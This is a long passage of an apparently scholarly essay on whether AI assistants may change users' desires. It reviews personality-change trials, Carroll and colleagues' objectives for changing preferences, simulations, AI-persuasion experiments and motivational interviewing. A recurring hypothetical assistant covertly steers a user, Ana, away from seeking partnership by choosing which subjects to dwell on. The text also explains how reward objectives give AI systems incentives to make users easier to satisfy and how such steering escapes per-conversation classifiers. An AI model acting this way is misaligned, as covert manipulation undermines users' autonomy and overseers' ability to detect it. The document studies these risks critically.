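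The evidence is better for psychiatric advance directives in general, most of which only state what treatment a patient would prefer. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, cites research showing that patients strongly support advance directives and that these directives significantly reduce involuntary admissions. But this research doesn't show whether patients whom doctors treated over their protests were glad afterwards. Van Melle and colleagues found few data on what patients and professionals think of self-binding directives, and the UK study also reports that evidence on patients' views is scarce.

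The circularity objection would not apply to these patients' approval in any case. Doctors who carry out a self-binding directive are trying to restore the person who signed it, so once she recovers she can judge the doctors by the values she had when she signed.

### Trials of deliberate personality change

Psychologists have tested whether people can change their own personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Traits affect what people want and how they pursue it, though they aren't desires themselves. Hudson et al. (2018) report that about 85–95% of participants in questionnaire studies want to change their traits. *Volitional personality change*, a review chapter, adds that they usually want this as a means to something else, such as more satisfying friendships. An assistant could therefore ask a shy man whether he wants to be extraverted or just wants friends.

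*Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week randomised experiments. People who started with the goal of increasing a trait tended to rate themselves higher on it over that time, and to report more of the daily behaviour that goes with it. One intervention trained participants to form implementation intentions, plans to do a particular thing when a particular situation arises, and it helped them change. The other intervention had no effect. The Psychologist pointed out that the study had no reports from friends or family, and that nobody knew how long the changes would last. Peer pressure might also have caused both the wish to change and the change itself. If it did, some participants were acting on the sort of imposed desire that is a problem for Frankfurt's theory.

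A larger randomised trial tested a smartphone coach against a waiting list. Stieger, Nißen and colleagues (2018) set out the plan in *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change*, and *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* summarises the results. The trial included 1,523 adults. Participants interacted twice a day for three months with a chatbot that gave them information, tasks, feedback and encouragement. The most common goals were to feel less negative emotion (26.7%), to be more conscientious (26.1%) and to be more extraverted (24.6%). People who received the coaching reported greater change in the trait they had chosen, and the researchers followed them up three months later.

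*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, which reanalyses the data, calls this the strongest evidence so far that an intervention can change broad traits in people who aren't patients. It also raises the possibility that the narrower traits within a broad one change differently. Someone who asks to be more conscientious might become tidier when she wanted to work harder.

Participants' own ratings call for some caution, since anyone who has worked on a trait for three months has a motive to believe it has changed. The review chapter describes the changes across several studies as moderate and slow. PEACH relied on simple techniques, but an assistant that knows the user well and can talk about anything might change her faster or in ways she didn't ask for, so she should be more precise about what she wants from it.

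### What Ana would have to ask for

If Ana asked only to be happier about work, she would be permitting anything from a new hobby to Arneson's pill. She needs to name a target, such as caring less about becoming a partner while remaining as ambitious about the quality of her work. She also needs to choose the method. She might let the assistant remind her of her Friday afternoons and suggest an evening course, but not let it avoid the subject of the promotion committee or try to influence her late at night. Repeated reminders may influence her without giving her new reasons, but she has chosen them, much as the smoker chooses hypnosis.

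She should also set limits. For example, the assistant shouldn't weaken her trust in her own judgement or encourage her to withdraw from the promotion process before she has decided. The request could lapse after three months unless she renews it.

Checkpoints are harder to design, because Ana will have changed slightly each month when the assistant asks whether she is happy with the change. At the start she could write down why she wants it and what would make her regret it, then compare her later answers with what she wrote. A friend who doesn't work for the firm could read both. The friend's role is modelled on the second signature in the German directives, but the friend could only pause the process, not force Ana to continue.

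Ana must be able to stop the change at any time without giving a reason. The smoker can sensibly ask the assistant to wait before letting her cancel, because her cravings pass. Ana would have no such reason to discount a change of mind. Stopping wouldn't restore any ambition she had already lost, so the assistant should warn her of this beforehand and go slowly.

If Ana had made such a request, the reminders about Friday afternoons that wronged her in the original case would be help she had asked for. Teaching might still not be the better life for her, and she couldn't fully know what she would become, but she would have chosen to take that risk. In the partnership case as it stands, she has only complained late in the evening, and the assistant can't treat a complaint as a request. It could ask her the next day whether she wants to care less about partnership or wants more help getting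 it.

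## Whether an AI can be given an objective that copes with changing desires

An assistant will ask Ana what she wants only if its training has disposed it to ask. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some objective, so they might look for an objective under which steering Ana never raises the score. Carroll and colleagues, who described Alice's conflicting instructions, compared eight candidate objectives and found a flaw in each.

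### A model in which the person changes

AI researchers usually model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, known as the horizon. If researchers use the reward to represent what a person wants, they assume that she will always want the same things.

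Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. They add a set of evaluative states the person might be in, each with its own way of scoring the AI's actions. An evaluative state includes anything that affects how she scores the AI's actions, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as desires. The AI's actions can change her evaluative state as well as the world, and the same action can score well under one evaluative state and badly under another.

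Changing desires cause no trouble if one policy is best according to every evaluative state the person could reach. If no policy is, the situation is normatively ambiguous. A developer could treat the person's evaluative state as part of the world and use a single reward that depends on it, but would still have to decide which state's scores to use.

The model defines influence relative to the inaction baseline, which is how a person's desires would have developed if the AI had done nothing. A policy influences her if it changes how likely she is to pass through the various evaluative states. An objective gives the AI an incentive to influence her if every policy that is best by that objective influences her. This definition includes side effects, so it is broader than reshaping.

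### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and doesn't want to see any. At each step, the AI can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him a non-believer or turns him back into one. By his original standards, doing nothing scores 10 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and being shown more conspiracy theories at +100.

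Suppose the AI maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first act of influence scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and each later one scores +100. Over two steps, influencing him scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI should convert him at once and keep him converted. The result depends on whose judgement counts:

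| Who scores all three steps | Do nothing | Influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |

If Bob really hated the idea, he could score it far enough below −100 to block the influence over any given horizon. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores until the influence again produced the higher total, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no natural end. The totals also depend on the assumption, as Ana's did, that a point is worth the same before and after the change.

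### The would-be poet

Judging everything by Bob's original desires protects him only because he starts out with sensible ones. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his desires, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the AI would convert him back. Asking him again every few months might not help, since by then he would say he wanted more of the same. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They suggest that a therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage unhealthy habits of thought that its user would otherwise have come to question.

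Serving someone's initial desires can also change what he wants. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. An assistant that follows his initial desires would get him to write and keep him writing, however miserable he became. So ignoring a person's later desires doesn't remove the incentive to change them, because living the life he wants now may change what he wants.

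Letting Derek judge at the end doesn't help him either. The best policy under that objective is to encourage him at every step except the last and then stop. He presumably gives up poetry, recovers his old ambition and looks back with approval on years that he hated.

### Eight objectives

In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that a person in evaluative state θ would give to what happens at step t. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₑ at the end. Σ sums over all the steps. For each objective, the AI maximises the expected value of the formula.

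| Objective | Formula | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Often rewards making her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Σ r(θₑ, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection, and favours converting Bob even over one step |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | An AI that ignores later desires seems to have no reason to change them | Can lock her desires in, or make her miserable as with Derek |
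| Natural shifts reward | Σ of r(θ, t), averaged over the states she would probably be in at step t under inaction | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Can't help her improve on those changes, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave her evaluative states developing as under inaction | With influence ruled out, serving present desires looks safe | Often leaves the AI with little it may do |
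| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to profit from changed desires | Some influence pays immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θₚ, t), where θₚ is a state chosen as the right judge | If one evaluative state is the best judge, the AI should use it | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can move her away from it |
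| ParetoUD | Find a policy that every reachable θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that can't be improved for one θ without lowering another's score | No version of her should lose compared with inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly maximise real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, and reading it can change the preferences they use to rate it. Carroll and colleagues accept that these comparisons simplify how the systems work.

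### Why a different horizon doesn't help

A developer could try to solve Bob's problem by making the AI look only two steps ahead. A short horizon prevents influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for influence that greatly lowers the AI's reward at first. But it also makes the AI ignore later harm. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the site, so a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn that making people addicted increases its reward.

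Carroll and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, maximising real-time reward over a long horizon favours influencing the person. They consider a deterministic world in which a person has two possible evaluative states, and the AI can move her from the first to the second but not back. If her long-run average satisfaction after the change can be higher than the best average she could have without it, every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough.

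The proof works because the loss from the change is finite and the benefit keeps accumulating. Suppose Ana gets 4 units of satisfaction a year if the assistant leaves her alone and 9 if it changes her, and that the change causes a one-time loss of 20 units. She gains 5 units a year, so after more than four years her gains outweigh the loss. A developer could add a fixed penalty for changing her, but that would only lengthen the time before the gains outweighed the loss and the penalty together.

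The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since he goes back to normal when the AI stops. It also describes the best policy, which a system in training may never find. But the theorem still makes real-time reward a bad choice for an assistant that someone may use for decades, because the incentive to make its user easier to satisfy doesn't depend on anything unusual about Bob.

### The personal trainer

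Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it does, she becomes energetic and then wants it to nudge her even when she is tired and would rather it didn't.

Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let the AI convert Bob. The model's states, scores and transitions are identical in the two cases, so no objective that depends only on these can permit the nudge and forbid the conversion. One could reply that the cases would differ if the model included everything relevant, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could elicit all that information and express it as scores.

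The example works best against a developer who hopes better data about satisfaction will settle the matter, and less well against someone who judges influence by its means. A nudge that Diana can see and ignore differs from a stream of misleading videos, but the model represents both as an action that changes her state. The model also can't directly record what people think about being changed. Ana can score a life in which she teaches, but can't separately score having software lead her to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences, which would help, but developers would still have to decide what to do if the change altered those preferences too.

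### A veto for every possible self

With ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues try to permit good influence without defining which influence is legitimate. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy passes this test if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction under every evaluative state that any policy could produce, not just those of Ana's two possible later selves. "Pareto" refers to the rule for choosing among the policies that pass.

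In Bob's case, only inaction passes the test. By his original standards, each step of influence leaves him 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so he vetoes any policy that includes one. Diana's tired self vetoes every nudge for the same reason. Ana's present self prefers her current life to teaching by 4 to 3, so she would veto the change too. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is often too strict. They add that if an AI can't do anything unambiguously good in some setting, developers should reconsider whether to build it.

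But a tutor or a therapy chatbot is largely meant to influence people. The test also becomes stricter as an AI becomes more persuasive. Suppose an assistant could help a smoker quit, and she would be glad of it both before and after quitting. If the assistant could also turn her into someone who loves smoking, the test gives that possible version of her a veto too, although she would exist only if the assistant did something it shouldn't. Howard's comparison of futures avoids this problem by including only the relevant ones, but then someone has to decide which futures are relevant.

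The test can also be too permissive, since every self can approve of a policy that leaves the person feeling worse. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day but would like to drink two, and he scores each day at −1. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two units but aims for three. He is worried and short of his new target, so he scores each day at −5. ParetoUD still selects the policy of frightening him, because his original self is pleased that he drinks more and his anxious self would rather drink two units than one. Neither self compares being anxious with not being anxious, presumably because each judges both policies from its own state of mind.

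### Whether assistance needs an optimum

Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that an AI could still assist people acceptably. People have no theory of which desires should count when a friend's desires are changing, but they mostly help in acceptable ways. Societies also hold elections, although no voting rule has every property one would want. An assistant might likewise make acceptable trade-offs without maximising any objective that could be called the right one.

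This seems correct as a point about ethics. A good teacher doesn't need to know the best possible life for each pupil. But friends and teachers have limited time and skill, so they do limited damage if they are wrong about what is good for someone. If a developer trains an assistant to maximise a score for acceptable behaviour, the assistant may find unacceptable behaviour that scores well. The comparison with elections is also incomplete, because voters can agree on a rule before they know who will win, whereas nobody has asked Ana how to weigh her present self against her later one. The reply works best if she helps to decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

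An assistant that adds up its rewards across all the requests it receives has a reason to steer its user towards requests that are easier to satisfy. To avoid this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant an incomplete ranking, with preferences only between outcomes that involve the same requests at the same times. While Ana wants help with partnership, the assistant would prefer giving her good help to bad. But it would have no preference between her continuing to ask about partnership and her starting to ask about teaching, so it would gain nothing by moving her towards either. They admit that nobody knows how to build this into large systems. An assistant with no preference about which requests it received might also be careless about changing Ana by accident.

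They also consider having the AI serve the desires a person would have if she were better informed. That would handle a mistake about partners' hours, but not a change in what Ana wants for its own sake, since neither her old desire nor her new one need be better informed than the other.

For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train an assistant to meet people's standards for good assistance. They suggest that a good assistant would be unsure what its user values and would accept that some options can't be ranked. It would help her make an informed choice without trying to optimise her life. It would let her values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. They think chatbot training already works partly like this, because the people who rate answers mostly judge whether they are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they satisfy the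 raters' own desires.

This is the most promising of these proposals for Ana, because it lets developers forbid covert steering directly instead of looking for a sum that happens not to reward steering. But covert steering is hard to rate. Someone who read one of Ana's late-evening conversations would probably find the assistant kind and tactful. Only someone who compared six months of conversations and noticed which subjects the assistant kept dropping would see the steering.

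### Simulations of anchoring to the past

If developers can't agree on how an assistant should handle change, it may seem cautious to build one that stays close to what its user has wanted so far. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind simulated what this might do to a whole population.

The standard simulation has 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each user's values, and another list represents the values that would best suit her social environment, which slowly changes. At every step, her values move a little at random, a little towards those of her neighbours in a social network, and a little towards those that suit the environment. They also move towards the assistant's picture of her, which is a running average of her past values. Her utility is higher the closer her values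 are to those that suit the environment. Where she relies on the assistant, her utility also depends on how well its picture of her fits.

The more strongly assistants influenced users in the simulations, the lower the users' utility and the longer they took to recover from a sudden change in the environment. Strongly influenced users went on relying on their assistants after such a change because each assistant still matched its user, even though neither suited the new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues also derive a formula for how far one user's values lag behind a steadily changing environment. With their standard settings, the lag is 20 steps if the assistant has no influence on her and 40 steps if it has the standard influence. With five times that influence, the lag is 120 steps, but it falls back to 40 if the assistant also updates its picture of her five times as fast.

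The assistants' pull can also slow change in society as a whole. In a variant of the model, the environment also adjusts to what people value. If it adjusts as fast as people adjust to it, and assistants have no pull, the environment changes at half the pace that outside forces alone would produce. The standard pull lowers this fraction to a third, and five times that pull lowers it to a seventh.

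These results depend heavily on how the model defines utility. It assumes that people do well to the extent that their values fit their environment, and that the environment changes in the right direction. Anything that slows adaptation then lowers utility almost by definition. By this measure, Mina's lack of interest in schooling could count as a good fit with her village. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that attachment to older values might protect people if their society were eroding its protections for human rights.

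The model also assumes that every user has an assistant, that all users and assistants respond in the same way, and that values move in proportion to each pull. But people sometimes move away from a view when someone presses it on them. The simulations are therefore a reason to test whether assistants hold people back, but not evidence that they do.

As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which an assistant weakens its pull on its user when her values no longer suit her environment, and restores it once she has caught up. In the simulation this frees her quickly, especially if the assistant also updates its picture of her faster. But the simulated assistant can measure how far her values are from the ones that suit her environment, while a real assistant would have to estimate this from indirect signs. With Ana, it would have to judge whether wanting partnership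 still suited her circumstances, and in the partnership case it had already decided that the desire didn't.

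## What AI systems have been shown to change in people

Tomašev and colleagues assumed in their simulations that assistants influence people's values. Experiments with real people show that one conversation with an AI can change what they say they think, and sometimes what they do. These changes don't necessarily mean that they want different things. A person's attitude to something (how far she is for or against it) may change because she has learned a fact, and she can give to a charity without coming to care more about its cause.

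### Attitudes and donations

The largest of these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved these ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent hours preparing. Among participants who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

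The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This supports limiting how much an assistant argues, which was one of the replies to the tireless arguer.

The fourth study measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group that had discussed something unrelated. Those who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

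Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the political conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, participants received another £1, and the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, meaning they had not publicly committed to its analysis beforehand. A small change might also not show up in a decision about £1. But if the AI had made people care much more about the charity's work, some of the increase in giving should have lasted.

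### Moral judgements

An April 2026 preprint, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, deals more directly with values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each rated how immoral eight situations were, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him.

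After rating each situation, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again. In four of the eight rounds the chatbot discussed the situation and tried to change the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and picked a direction at random if it was 5. In the four control rounds a different chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven participants rated all the situations once more 14–16 days later.

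Only 26 of those 47 had given any of the discussed situations a low enough rating for the chatbot to argue for strictness. Their average ratings were:

| Condition | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is large. For strictness they give 1.58 straight after the conversation and 2.27 two weeks later, although the abstract puts the largest effect at 2.07. For leniency they give 0.74 and 1.04, or 0.83 and 1.05 with all 47 participants included. Their method of calculating d, one of several, gives high values. Dividing the immediate changes by the spread of the first ratings gives about 1.4 for strictness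 and 0.5 for leniency. The second and third ratings did not differ significantly, although the abstract says the effects grew over the two weeks.

The chatbot had less influence on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Overall, their views shifted modestly straight after the conversation, but the shift had disappeared by the follow-up two weeks later. The only significant change in either direction was at the follow-up, when participants whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness wanted more punishment.

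A weakness of the design is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them (regression to the mean). To check for this, the researchers split the control situations into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five-minute chat, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, ratings of the high-rated control situations became significantly more lenient without any persuasion, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but because the control ratings were moving towards the persuaded ones, the chatbot's own contribution was probably smaller after two weeks than the table suggests.

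Five minutes of thinking about a situation might also moderate an extreme opinion, no matter who the person is talking to. The control conversation was about dogs and cats, so it can't rule this out. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the same situation without taking a side.

It is also doubtful that the chatbot changed anyone's values, as opposed to their judgements of particular cases. It was instructed to argue for leniency by citing things such as pressure on the wrongdoer or missing information. Someone who then judged the manager less harshly might care about fairness as much as before but think this case was less clear than it had looked.

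### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and the control chatbot about equally likable and equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues inferred from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind and still like it. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was doing would have been a better test.

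Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or ask them to guess, because most took part several times and the question could have affected later conversations. They did ask whether the other party had lied or made things up, but the answers were almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. This is a problem for anyone who thinks influence is acceptable when it works through a person's assessment of reasons, because participants heard arguments and presumably thought about them without separating the good ones from the bad.

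A tool can also influence people without appearing to argue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and it changed both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. Teng and colleagues report that in a study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026), biased writing assistants shifted attitudes on social issues even when people were explicitly warned about the bias. If that result holds up, disclosure protects people less than its defenders hope. A warning still lets people refuse to use the tool, but it may not help them much once they have started.

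Participants who didn't notice the AI's influence might still mind it once they knew. To find out, researchers could tell them afterwards exactly what the AI had been trying to do and ask whether they minded. Chwang's theory of later consent would require Ana's assistant to do something similar.

### Judgements that people hand over

In experiments, researchers decide which way the AI pushes people, but in everyday use people often ask an assistant to judge for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

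They count a value judgement as distorted if it is inauthentic, meaning that it doesn't reflect the person's own values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest talks to an assistant about a plan to clear it, and comes under unconscious pressure to put economic needs first. She still has the facts right, but has lost touch with what matters to her. Since a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, which they say arises when users delegate moral judgements to the AI. Anthropic published the frequencies:

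| Potential for distortion | What it looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

A conversation has no such potential if the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing one. In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked the AI for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?" The AI often gave one, for instance by calling a partner toxic, and users rarely pushed back.

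Moral learning is hard to distinguish from distortion. The instructions for a related category, in which users hand over decisions, distinguish them partly by who supplies the value. Telling a user to take a job because she said she values stability serves her values, but telling her to take it because it pays more introduces a value of the AI's own, unless she has already said that pay is her priority. The instructions also treat repeated pushback as a sign that the user is working out her own view.

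These rules are sensible for spotting delegation, but they could misclassify both kinds of change that matter for Ana. If an assistant told her that good teaching is worth more than a title, and she agreed after a week of thought, she might have learned something, even though the value came from the assistant. In the partnership case, the assistant dwells on Friday afternoons that she already enjoys and never gives a verdict, so a classifier would probably find nothing wrong with any of those conversations.

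### What users' ratings reveal

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Users gave below-average approval to conversations with signs that they had actually made a distorted value judgement or acted against their values. But the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, which partly explains the low ratings. A more telling result is that users who seemed to have adopted a false belief with the AI's help gave more thumbs up than average. This is close to what the circularity objection would lead one to expect, since a person who has accepted a mistaken view will naturally think well of whoever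 confirmed it.

Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, developers who train assistants on such ratings have reason to worry. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers by predicting what people would prefer, on 360 artificial prompts that invited users to give up their own judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful answers by much, although users had appeared to prefer such answers.

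### What a classifier can't see

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. With only four levels, this is a loose standard, because a mild case rated as moderate counts as agreement. The frequencies are therefore better treated as rough estimates than as precise rates.

The main limitation, which a better classifier would not remove, is that the researchers looked at each conversation separately. They could not tell what a user valued beforehand, whether she later changed her mind, or what she would have thought without the AI. They found no case in the 1.5 million conversations in which a value judgement had actually become distorted. But they could recognise one only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation, so they would have missed a person whose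 values had changed without her noticing.

For similar reasons, the study can't show whether assistants are changing people more than they used to. The potential for distortion rose in the rated conversations over the year, but that could be because Claude changed, because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more willing to discuss personal matters.

### Whether anyone's desires changed

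It is well established that a short conversation with an AI can shift political attitudes, and there is good evidence that it can affect a small donation made straight afterwards. A small effect on attitudes can last for months. The evidence that moral judgements stay changed for two weeks is weaker, because it comes from one small study with an imperfect control. Nobody in these studies measured the effect of months of influence from the same assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them.

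None of these studies shows a lasting change in what people want for its own sake that was made for their benefit and that they judged both before and after. The experimenters chose which way to influence participants in order to test persuasion, not to benefit them. They asked participants to judge policies and other people's conduct, but not whether they would want to be changed or were glad of it later. The trial of a smartphone coach for personality change comes closer because participants chose the change, but it measured traits rather than desires.

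A suitable experiment would be difficult to run. Researchers would have to ask people what they want, why they want it, and what they would think of wanting something else. They would then have to influence a random subset and question everyone again months later. If the researchers explained their aim beforehand, they would be testing a change that the participants had authorised, but if they concealed it, they would be doing to the participants what Ana's assistant does to her.

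The partnership case assumes that the assistant can lead Ana to care about teaching for its own sake, and that she will stay content. A developer could not rely on any of these studies to justify acting on that assumption, because the best evidence of lasting effects is a shift of about two points out of a hundred in people's opinions of government policy.

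## Counselling that steers people towards change

Counsellors were trying to change people for their own good long before AI assistants existed, and one popular method resembles what Ana's assistant does. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor talks to someone who is in two minds about a change and draws out the client's own reasons for making it. William Miller, an American psychologist who worked on addiction, first described the method in 1983 and went on to develop it with Stephen Rollnick of Cardiff University. Researchers have since published more than 2,000 controlled trials of it, according to Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, in *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?*

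### How the method works

*From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026) describes four overlapping stages in the method: engaging, focusing, evoking and planning. The counsellor first builds enough trust for an honest conversation. She and the client then settle on a particular change to discuss, such as drinking less. Next she gets him to say why he might want it, and if he seems ready, they plan how he could do it. She can return to an earlier stage at any point, for instance if he hesitates over the plan.

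While evoking, the counsellor listens for "change talk", the client's statements in favour of changing, and "sustain talk", his statements in favour of staying as he is. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) explain that she deliberately draws out and reinforces change talk and takes care not to reinforce sustain talk. They think an ambivalent client is stuck because his reasons on each side cancel out, so giving both sides equal attention would leave him stuck.

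Suppose Tom tells a counsellor that a few pints after work are the only way he can relax, but that last Saturday he was hungover and snapped at his daughter. The counsellor replies, "You didn't like how you were with her," though "It helps you unwind" would also have been accurate. Tom agrees and talks about his daughter for several minutes. The counsellor asks what a good Saturday would be like, and he says he would take his daughter swimming. When he adds that his friends would find him dull if he drank less, she says the decision is his and asks what else he would do with his weekends. At the end, she summarises the conversation, mentioning his friends briefly and discussing the swimming at length.

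The counsellor has steered Tom by choosing which remark to reflect, what to ask next and what to put in the summary. She never argued with him, and every reason came from him. But he arrived with about as many reasons to carry on as to cut down, and he has spent most of the session explaining why he should cut down.

According to Miller, this works because people who argue for a position on something important to them tend to move towards it, as long as they don't feel coerced. Forsberg and colleagues report that counsellors influence the balance between change talk and sustain talk, and that this balance predicts whether clients later change. That correlation alone doesn't show that the talking causes the change, since clients who were about to change anyway may have more to say in its favour.

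A counsellor can also push too far. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial with drug users in which the manual required every session to end with a plan, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients sounded more committed as the session went on, and as a group they stayed almost entirely off drugs for a year. The others stopped expressing any commitment as soon as the planning began, and they kept using drugs, though about half as often as before.

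### When to steer and when to stay neutral

Miller has no doubt that counsellors influence their clients' decisions. In *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"* (2012), he says that many therapists are uncomfortable with this, and that they worry more when the client isn't aware of it. Some counsellors steer their clients without knowing it. Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, denied that he encouraged some kinds of remark more than others, but his student Charles Truax analysed transcripts of his sessions and found that Rogers did.

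Miller therefore wants counsellors to decide consciously whether to steer. He calls deliberate neutrality about a client's choice "equipoise." In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (2012), he says he would steer a drunk driver, who endangers other people, and a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine. He would stay neutral when a client is deciding whether to have children. He is less sure about an adolescent considering whether to use condoms.

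For doubtful cases he borrows a test from the psychologist Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether the waitress would accept the counsellor having no opinion. The waitress would presumably object to neutrality about drunk driving. But the test is better at identifying irresponsible neutrality than irresponsible steering, because many taxpayers have firm opinions about who should have children.

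A counsellor who chooses equipoise can use a decisional balance, exploring the benefits and costs of both changing and staying the same. She gives both sides the attention that Tom's counsellor gave to only one of them. According to UNC School of Medicine's *Counseling with Neutrality* (2025), Miller and Rollnick also advise her to tell the client that she intends to stay neutral, that exploring the dilemma may upset him, and that she will help him act on whatever he decides.

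The same openness would be more useful from a counsellor who isn't neutral. Tom knows the aim is to drink less, but he probably doesn't know why the conversation keeps returning to Saturdays. His counsellor has a motive not to tell him because, according to Miller's explanation, the method depends on the client not feeling unduly influenced.

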